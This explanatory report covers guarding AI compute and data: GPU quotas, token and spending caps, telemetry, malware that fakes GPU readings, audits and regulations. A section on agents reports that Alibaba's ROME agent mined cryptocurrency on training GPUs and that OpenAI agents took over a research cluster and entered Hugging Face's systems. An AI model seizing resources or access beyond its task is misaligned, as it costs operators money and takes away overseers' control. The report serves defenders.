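An agent that takes five times as many steps costs 25 times as much to run. Some providers charge less for text the model has already read, which lowers these costs. Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends blocking runaway agents and having a person approve expensive actions. The simplest way to do this is to set a maximum number of steps, after which the agent needs a person's approval to continue.

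### Checking a job before it starts

On a GPU cluster, users send their jobs to a scheduler, which can check each one before giving it any GPUs:

1. It takes the owner's name from the login, so that users can't type in someone else's.
2. It requires a project, a purpose and an end time.
3. It checks that the container image is an approved one.
4. It checks that the job fits the team's quota, the largest number of GPUs (or hardware partitions) that the team may use at once.
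5. It attaches a label with these details, so that staff can trace every GPU-hour to an owner.

The scheduler stops a job at its end time unless the owner has extended it. This catches forgotten jobs, which are probably the most common kind of waste.

A quota of eight GPUs allows 5,760 GPU-hours in a 30-day month, so a team that needs only 1,000 should have a monthly limit as well. A per-account quota also fails if one person can open many accounts, since ten accounts with eight GPUs each add up to 80 GPUs. The operator needs a limit for the whole customer or department, and the people who run jobs shouldn't be able to raise it.

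An employee can label a personal job "fine-tuning test", and the scheduler can't detect the false label. If the team's manager is sent a monthly list of jobs and their costs, they may notice the job because they know the team's work.

A job's label can also point to the wrong person, because it shows only which account ran the job. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (2026) describes intruders who had full control of a company's Linux servers but mined cryptocurrency under the identities of several ordinary users, because activity by the top-level administrator sets off more alerts. If the scheduler sends users a daily summary of the jobs run under their accounts, they can report any they don't recognise.

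### Limiting tokens and spending

The insurance clerks don't reserve GPUs. They send questions to a shared model, so the gateway has to limit them. Many gateways count requests, but Palo Alto Networks, a security company, warns that this offers little protection against expensive ones. A limit of 60 requests a minute allows very different amounts of work:

60 × 2,000 tokens = 120,000 tokens a minute

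60 × 128,000 tokens = 7.68 million tokens a minute

Counting tokens is fairer. In a common method, each user has an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum. If it refills at 10,000 tokens a minute and holds at most 200,000, the most that a user can spend in t minutes is:

200,000 + 10,000 × t

That is 800,000 tokens in the first hour. A clerk can submit a few long policies at once, but nobody can keep up that pace for long.

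The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the gateway can reserve enough tokens for the longest answer it allows, then return any that are unused. Without the reservation, a user could send 50 requests at once, and all of them might pass the check before the gateway had counted any. OWASP also recommends limits on input size, running time and the number of waiting requests.

A spending cap converts usage into money and refuses requests once a set amount is gone. If the insurer buys its answers from an outside provider, and each of its 20,000 daily questions uses 3,000 tokens, a normal day costs:

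20,000 × 3,000 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $180

A daily cap of $300 leaves room for busy days and limits what a thief with a stolen gateway key can spend. But a thief who uses up the $300 cuts off every clerk until the next day. Smaller caps for each team and person prevent this.

### Calculating the possible loss

The cost of misused GPUs has three factors:

loss = GPUs allowed by the quota × price per GPU-hour × hours until detection

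Suppose an intruder uses 64 GPUs at $3 an hour from eight on Friday evening until staff return at eight on Monday morning, 60 hours later:

64 × $3 × 60 = $11,520

With a quota of eight GPUs, the same weekend costs:

8 × $3 × 60 = $1,440

If someone also notices within two hours, the cost is:

8 × $3 × 2 = $48

A low quota slows down honest teams that occasionally need more GPUs, so the operator can set a low default and let a manager approve temporary increases. Faster detection doesn't slow these teams down, but it limits misuse only if someone stops the job promptly. If an alert is sent on Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, the job can run all weekend.

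The operator can't control the rental price. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) reported a 38% jump in GPU rental costs, which would raise the cost of the unlimited weekend to about $15,900. The formula also leaves out stolen data and the delay to everyone else's work, which can matter more than the rent.

### Why billing alerts are late

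Before a billing alert goes out, each cloud service records what a customer used, and the billing system collects the records, prices them and compares the total with a threshold. Someone then has to read the alert. Any of these steps can take hours, but Sysdig saw intruders send 61,000 requests to a hosted model within three hours.

The threshold itself often causes a longer delay. Suppose the insurer normally spends $300 a day on GPUs and has set an alert at $8,000 a month. An intruder who mines on eight GPUs around the clock adds $576 a day. If the mining starts on the first of the month, the total reaches the threshold after:

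$8,000 ÷ ($300 + $576) ≈ 9.1 days

By then the intruder has cost the insurer about $5,300. If the mining starts on the 20th, when the insurer has already spent $5,700, the alert comes after 2.6 days. An alert that compares each hour's spending with spending in the same hour a week earlier would catch both cases as soon as the usage data arrived.

Many services also add machines automatically when demand rises. Palo Alto Networks points out that this hides abuse until spending crosses a threshold, because the service never slows down. A company that owns its GPUs, or rents them for a fixed monthly price, may never see the misuse on a bill, but its own jobs take longer.

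### What GPU readings show

Unusual GPU use shows up in telemetry sooner than in a bill, because monitoring programs can read telemetry every second. They get it from NVML, a library that NVIDIA supplies with its drivers. The main readings are memory in use, temperature, power draw, clock speed and utilisation. Utilisation is the share of time in which the GPU was running at least one program, so a small program that keeps only a few cores busy can show 100%.

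*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared several workloads on an NVIDIA L40S. Training showed 100% utilisation and drew 349 W. A program that reads memory the way a Rowhammer attack does also showed 100% utilisation, but drew only 237 W because it spent its time waiting for memory. A stand-in for a cryptocurrency miner drew 87 W, twice as much as the idle card, while utilisation still read 0%.

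An operator who looked only at utilisation would have concluded that the card running the miner was idle. But the experiment doesn't show how miners usually behave, because it used one card and an imitation miner that drew a quarter of the power of training. Someone trying to earn money from a stolen GPU has good reason to use more of it.

A cryptocurrency miner that uses the GPU fully can look much like a busy language model, since both do arithmetic for hours. Most of what a language model does is multiply matrices. According to Uko, miners of the cryptocurrency Pearl also multiply matrices, filled with random numbers, and the system doesn't check whether the work came from a real AI program. This makes Pearl mining even harder to tell apart from a language model.

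Changes over time reveal more than a single reading. *Minos* (2026) recorded the power draw of AMD's MI300X GPU. A small Llama model produced power spikes throughout its run, while LSMS, a scientific program, stayed near idle most of the time, with occasional bursts. An operator who knows a service's usual pattern can notice when it changes, although a new model or a busy day also changes it.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trained a program to recognise AI model training from NVML readings. The data came from 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 programs unrelated to machine learning. The researchers had disguised 59 of the training jobs as something else. Taking the readings did not slow programs down, whereas an earlier method, which identified types of inference with 87 to 93% accuracy, made them take at least 13 times as long.

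The detector was meant to support a possible international agreement to restrict large training runs. An operator could use the same approach to find a training job on a GPU meant for inference, but only if the readings are accurate.

### SANSAR's invented readings

In late October 2026, the security company Elastic observed malware that falsified GPU readings. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports that the intruders entered through an exposed Ray service, gained root access and installed cryptocurrency miners for the main processor and the GPU. They also installed a modified version of NVML, NVIDIA's library for monitoring GPUs. On an infected machine, monitoring programs that used this library showed a GPU utilisation of 0%, a random temperature between 36 and 46 °C and a random power draw between 100 and 200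 W.

A second component hid the miners' processes and files. It was part of the machine's start-up files, so it could load again after a restart. An administrator who logged in to find out why a server was slow would have seen an idle GPU and no suspicious programs.

The invented values contain clues that they are fake. An L40S draws about 44 W when idle, so a reading of 100 to 200 W at 0% utilisation should look odd. If the malware picks a new random number for every reading, the reported temperature can also jump several degrees from one second to the next, while a real heatsink warms and cools gradually. A monitoring program could therefore raise an alert when the readings for a supposedly idle card show high power draw or sudden temperature changes.

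Such a rule would be worth having, but the next version of the malware could show 44 W and a steady 36 °C. Some large cards also draw well over 100 W when idle, and *Minos* gives about 170 W for the MI300X. More checks on the same machine don't solve the problem, because an intruder with root access can change those too.

### Checking against records outside the host

The operator needs records that an intruder on the server can't reach. A power meter in the rack measures the electricity that the server really uses. A server with eight H100s, each drawing up to 700 W, gives a clear example:

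8 × 700 W = 5,600 W that the GPUs can draw

8 × 200 W = 1,600 W, the most that SANSAR's readings can add up to

If the miner runs all eight cards at full power, the meter shows at least 4,000 W more than the readings account for. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that measures power. An intruder with root access may be able to tamper with it, so a meter in the rack is better evidence. Neither reliably detects a miner that draws little power. The imitation miner on the L40S added about 44 W, or 350 W for eight cards, which might be hard to distinguish from changes in the power used by the fans and main processors.

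Network records can help detect a mining program that uses too little power to be noticed, because it still has to send its results somewhere. The SANSAR malware received its commands through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from and where it goes. It included a tool that helps Tor traffic get past blocks, so looking for known Tor connections might not be enough. The firewall outside the server that limits its outgoing traffic should therefore raise an alert at any attempt to reach a destination that isn't on the allowed list.

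The scheduler's log shows which GPUs should be busy. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes how researchers collected GPU readings every second on a large academic cluster and matched them by time and GPU with the records of the scheduler, Slurm, to link each second of use to a job. They did this to measure wasted energy, but security staff can use the same method. Since the GPU readings came partly from NVML, the security version should add a power meter.

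| Scheduler's log | Readings from the host | Power meter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job | Idle | Low | The GPU is free |
| No job | Idle | High | Someone has falsified the readings, or the meter is wrong |
| No job | Busy | High | A program is running outside the scheduler |
| Job | Idle | Low | The job is stuck or waiting for data |
| Job | Busy | High | Normal work, or misuse under a valid label |

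SANSAR belongs in the second row. Its miners ran outside the scheduler, but the intruders' first commands, including one that listed the GPUs, ran as Ray jobs. Intruders may be able to tamper with the log on an exposed scheduler, but if the operator had immediately copied Ray's log to another machine, the copy would have shown jobs that no employee had submitted.

The last row is the hardest case because all three records match. To identify an employee's private job or a miner hidden in a customer's app, the operator has to check the network connections and ask the owner for an explanation.

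A customer who rents a cloud server usually can't read the rack's power meter. The insurer could instead have its gateway, which runs on a separate machine, measure how many tokens per second the inference server produces. If the rate falls by a third under the same load, another program may be using the GPU, though a software update could also be the cause. *MagTracer* (2023) detected cryptocurrency mining with a magnetic sensor placed against the computer. Malware on the computer could not reprogram the sensor.

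### Agents that went beyond their task

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training Alibaba's agent model ROME, describes an agent that used some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, although no task required it. The team first learned of this through alerts from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then matched their times with system readings and training logs.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents pooled computing power across evaluations that should have been separate and took control of a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An alert about unusual credential use exposed the activity on 19 July. The agents had also entered Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

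Both companies were first alerted by a forbidden connection or an odd login, not by a high GPU reading. They expected their GPUs to be busy, so extra work was easy to miss. The ROME team at first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured firewall. It identified the agent because the alerts came when the agent was running code, which the team could not have known without the agent's logs.

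The same limits work for agents as for people, as long as each agent has its own identity. An agent that uses an employee's login also uses the employee's quota, and its jobs appear under the employee's name. The system that ran ROME's tasks gives each task an isolated environment, allocates resources centrally and can restrict each task's network access separately. An operator can add a spending cap and an end time for each task. These limits can't prevent every break-out, but they reduce what an agent can use before someone notices.

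### False alarms

Misuse is rare compared with honest work, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 jobs a day, one of which is a miner, and a rule based on power readings wrongly flags 2% of the honest jobs:

999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false alarms a day

Staff who find 20 innocent jobs for every miner will soon stop looking carefully. If the operator also requires a suspicious network connection, and that rule independently flags another 2%, the false alarms fall to:

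999 × 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.4 a day

Requiring both rules to agree misses more miners than using either rule alone. If each rule independently catches 90% of miners, both rules flag only 81%. The operator can therefore raise an urgent alert when both rules agree and review cases that only one rule flags each week.

More detailed monitoring would further reduce false alarms, but it intrudes on customers' privacy. Even power readings can help reveal whether a company is training a model or serving one, and a competitor could use their timing to infer when a new model is coming. A provider should limit who can see each customer's readings, and can replace the per-second figures with hourly totals after a few weeks. Prompts are much more sensitive because they can contain personal information, such as the claims and medical details of the insurer's customers. Staff should open them only when other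 evidence points to misuse and the content could show whether it occurred.

### When to stop a job

An automatic shutdown is quick, but a mistake can cost more than the misuse. Suppose a rule wrongly stops a training run on 1,000 GPUs that saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart. On average, the run loses 19.5 minutes:

1,000 × $3 × 19.5 ÷ 60 = $975

A miner on eight of those GPUs costs $24 an hour, so a person could spend an hour checking the alert before shutting anything down. Mistakenly shutting down a service such as the insurer's assistant leaves every clerk without answers, and an attacker who knows the rule could trigger a shutdown on purpose. OWASP recommends designing services to keep some functions running under heavy load.

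Waiting also has risks beyond the GPU bill. On 27 June 2026, three weeks before the cluster takeover was discovered, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI now says that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

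The operator can take smaller steps before a full shutdown. It can block the job's internet connections but keep the connections between its GPUs. This stops a typical miner from earning and keeps data from leaving, but lets a legitimate training run continue. The operator can also freeze the job owner's quota so that no new jobs start. If the evidence grows stronger, staff can save a checkpoint and a copy of the machine's disk and memory, pause the job and cancel its credentials.

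Some cases justify an immediate stop, such as a job with no known owner that connects to a mining service, or an agent that has started using an administrator's credentials. The operator should write these cases down in advance and authorize the person on duty at night to act on them.

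## What do laws and standards require?

Laws set rules on data security and recovery because leaks and lost data harm customers as well as the operator, whereas limits on GPU use mainly protect the operator's own money. Regulators can fine an organisation that breaks these laws. Standards are usually optional, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets some of them. Guidance from governments and research institutes is voluntary and usually covers AI in the most detail.

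### Binding law

| Law | Encryption | Restore tests | Computing resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 (personal data, EU) | Where the risk justifies it | Regular tests of security measures, at no set interval | Systems must be resilient; nothing specific to GPUs |
| DORA (financial firms, EU) | Based on a risk assessment | Periodic tests of backups, yearly tests of continuity plans | Spare capacity, and monitoring of capacity |
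| AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk AI, EU) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though backup plans are one accepted route to robustness | Not mentioned |
| HIPAA Security Rule (health data, US) | Required unless the organisation documents why it isn't reasonable | Same terms as encryption | Not mentioned |

Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, names encryption as one suitable measure and requires the ability to restore personal data "in a timely manner" after an incident. It doesn't specify a number of hours, so the insurer has to be able to justify its own 24-hour target for old conversations. The law covers conversations, logs and embeddings that relate to a person. It doesn't cover stolen GPU time or a downloaded model that contains no personal data, unless the intruder could also reach personal data. If a thief takes only ciphertext and has no key, the organisation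 usually doesn't have to notify the people concerned.

DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to most EU banks and insurers since January 2025 and is much more specific about backups. Firms must set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function. If they restore data on their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original ones. Under the detailed rules, firms that can't encrypt data in use must process it in a separate, protected environment or take equivalent measures. This applies to almost every language model, since almost all of them process unencrypted data, but confidential computing isn't required. Firms must also plan capacity for systems that use many resources or take long to buy, which fits GPUs well. The purpose is to avoid running short, so a firm could comply and still not notice a cryptocurrency miner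 on its GPUs.

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, for example by poisoning the training data. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The technical standards meant to help companies comply aren't finished. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that some had been out for consultation in the spring and others were awaiting final approval.

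The insurer's assistant probably isn't high-risk. In insurance, the Act's list covers systems that assess risks or set prices for individuals' life and health policies, while the assistant only looks up what a policy covers. Separately, since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. This is the closest any of these four laws comes to requiring GPU protection.

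### US health data

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers health insurers, hospitals and companies that handle patient data for them, which can include an AI company that hosts a hospital's model. Its Security Rule requires backups, but an organisation can skip encryption or testing its recovery plan if it documents why the measure isn't reasonable and uses an equivalent one where it can. It can only justify this if it has assessed its risks properly. The US health department's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) cites audits from 2016 and 2017 in which only 31% of the organisations had protected patient data through risk analysis.

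That document, published in January 2025, proposes to make encryption compulsory with limited exceptions. It would also require organisations to have written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours, and to restore a sample of their backups every month. Organisations must already have a recovery plan for damage to systems that contain patient data. The proposal would extend this duty to other systems that the data's security or availability depends on, which could include a gateway that stores no patient records.

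None of these proposed HIPAA requirements is law yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The law firm suspects that only the less controversial parts will survive. One disputed part would require encryption to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards". The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that the proposal doesn't name any such standards.

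In November 2026, HHS finalised a separate HIPAA rule that is part of the Privacy Rule and leaves the security duties unchanged. It gives patients faster access to their records and governs sharing with apps (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*).

### Standards that an auditor can check

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international security standard. An auditor certifies the organisation's management system, meaning the way it identifies risks, chooses controls and checks that they work. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls. One requires rules on cryptography and key management, another requires regularly tested backups, and a third requires capacity monitoring. The standard doesn't specify an algorithm, a test interval or a limit on GPU use. The organisation can leave out a control if it explains why, and it decides which systems the certificate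 covers.

ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, calls for organisations to document the computing resources that an AI system uses. This helps with an inventory but doesn't restrict anyone's use of them.

US federal agencies have to use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and cloud companies that sell to them usually have to pass an outside assessment based on it. NIST sorts systems by how much harm a failure would do and gives each level a baseline, or minimum set of controls. Each organisation using the catalogue fills in details such as how often to test.

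| Control | What it asks for | Lowest baseline that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| SC-12 | Create and manage encryption keys | Low |
| SC-28(1) | Use cryptography to prevent disclosure and modification of stored data | Moderate |
| CP-9 | Back up user data, system data and documentation | Low |
| CP-6 | Keep backups at an alternate site | Moderate |
| CP-9(1) | Test that backup media work and data is intact | Moderate |
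| CP-9(2) | Restore selected functions from a sample of backups | High |
| SC-6 | Allocate resources by priority or quota | None |

CP-9 therefore requires a system at the moderate level to have intact backups, but doesn't require restoring anything from them. CP-4 requires a test of the system's recovery plan, but a tabletop discussion can count as a test. A discussion would probably not have revealed that GitLab's storage bucket was empty. The catalogue also includes quotas, but no baseline requires them.

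SC-28(1) asks for protection against modification as well as disclosure, so disk encryption alone doesn't satisfy it for model weights.

### Guidance for AI systems

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that, like the insurer, run models built by someone else. It recommends encrypting weights, outputs and logs at rest, keeping the keys in a hardware security module, and making immutable backups, especially of logs. The agencies don't set a schedule for test restores or explain how to divide GPUs among users.

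For model weights, RAND recommends role-based access, hardware-based encryption, regular hash checks and backups in secure locations. Its list of controls for weights includes no restore test and no limit on computing power. It also presents backups as a defence against model theft, although each backup is another copy to steal. An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), advises keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems. A company can follow both pieces of advice by keeping few backups of secret weights and giving them separate keys and administrators.

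In NIST's Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues apply the institute's general security framework to AI. The desired outcome for stored data is that "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of data-at-rest are protected". They give this outcome the highest of three priorities for AI systems, but add only that "Standard cybersecurity practices apply". They consider the usual encryption and backups sufficient, even though the threats, such as poisoned training data, are partly new.

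They go further on backups and advise operators to "Maintain protected, regularly tested backups of critical AI assets". The assets they list are validated model versions, clean training data and configuration files. They also warn that an older version may have the same weakness as the current one, in which case restoring it doesn't help.

The profile recommends dedicated computing power for critical services and monitoring for programs that misuse local resources. But it advises watching the power and heat of GPU racks only for AI used in cyber defence. For other AI systems, the same entry again refers to standard practice. The entry on capacity suggests no quota or spending cap.

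The profile is still a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026, and Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) were still collecting suggestions for it in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, published in August. The fuller draft does not seem to have appeared by early December.

NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to particular kinds of AI. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed them "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" because an executive order required federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Older documents, including the Cyber AI Profile, keep their names.

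NIST has not published the overlay for language models. As of early December, it listed that overlay only as a proposed use case and offered an outline for predictive AI, such as programs that score loan applications. The outline assumes that the organisation already meets the moderate baseline (NIST, 2026). Unless the language model overlay adds sample restores and quotas, an operator could follow it without having either.

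### What an auditor accepts as proof

Auditors want records of what an organisation did as well as its written policy, preferably from systems that the people under review can't edit. For encryption, the insurer can export the key management service's log, which shows who used each key and who changed its permissions. For GPUs, a screenshot of the quota settings proves only that the quota existed on one day, so the insurer can export the settings, the history of changes to them and a record of a request that the scheduler refused.

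For backups, the best evidence is a dated report of a complete restore. One from the insurer might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and system | 10 November 2026, policy assistant |
| Backup | Locked copy at the second provider |
| Keys | Two of three recovery-key holders took part; the live key service logged no request from the test machine |
| Weights | 140 GB, hash matches the approved version |
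| Newest conversation | 3 minutes before the simulated failure (limit: 5 minutes) |
| First correct answer | After 3 hours 10 minutes (limit: 4 hours) |
| Fixed prompts | 4,940 of 5,000 tokens match (minimum: 4,900) |
| GPU quota | Two H100s; the scheduler refused a request for a third |
| Fault found | The account of a clerk who left in October worked again |
| Correction | Account closed the same day; the restore script must remove it by 24 November |
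| Signed by | The tester, and a reviewer from another team |

The entry about the live key service shows that the restore worked without that service. The fault also makes the report more credible, because an auditor can check after 24 November whether the script removes the old account. A year of reports without faults might mean that nobody looked for them.

Some regulators want similar records for AI. The US bank regulator's framework for examiners, OCC (2026), has separate parts on operational resilience, cybersecurity, testing and documentation. A bank that already keeps reports like this one will have less to prepare.

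### Passing an audit while exposed

Suppose the insurer gets an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its claims system and adds the assistant a month later. The certificate is still valid, but it doesn't cover the assistant's gateway, vector database or logs. A customer should therefore ask which systems the certificate covers.

Even a system within the scope can meet the wording of a control and still have little protection. Full-disk encryption meets a requirement to encrypt the conversation database at rest, but the database may still accept queries from anyone on the internet, as DeepSeek's did. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that a team has a GPU quota even if the quota is 1,000 and the team needs only eight.

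Auditors also check samples. Suppose five of an operator's 500 servers have unencrypted disks, and the auditor picks 25 servers at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is:

(475 × 474 × 473 × 472 × 471) ÷ (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) ≈ 77%

If its inventory is complete, the operator can check all 500 with a script every day and give the auditor the results.

A yearly audit also misses whatever changes in between, such as a model server that a developer opens to the internet the day after.

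The insurer can make its audit more useful by letting the auditor choose what to test. The auditor could pick a date without warning and watch staff restore that day's backup, try to reach the database from outside the company's network, and submit a job that exceeds the quota. These tests take longer than reading the company's policies, but they can reveal an open database or a backup that won't restore.
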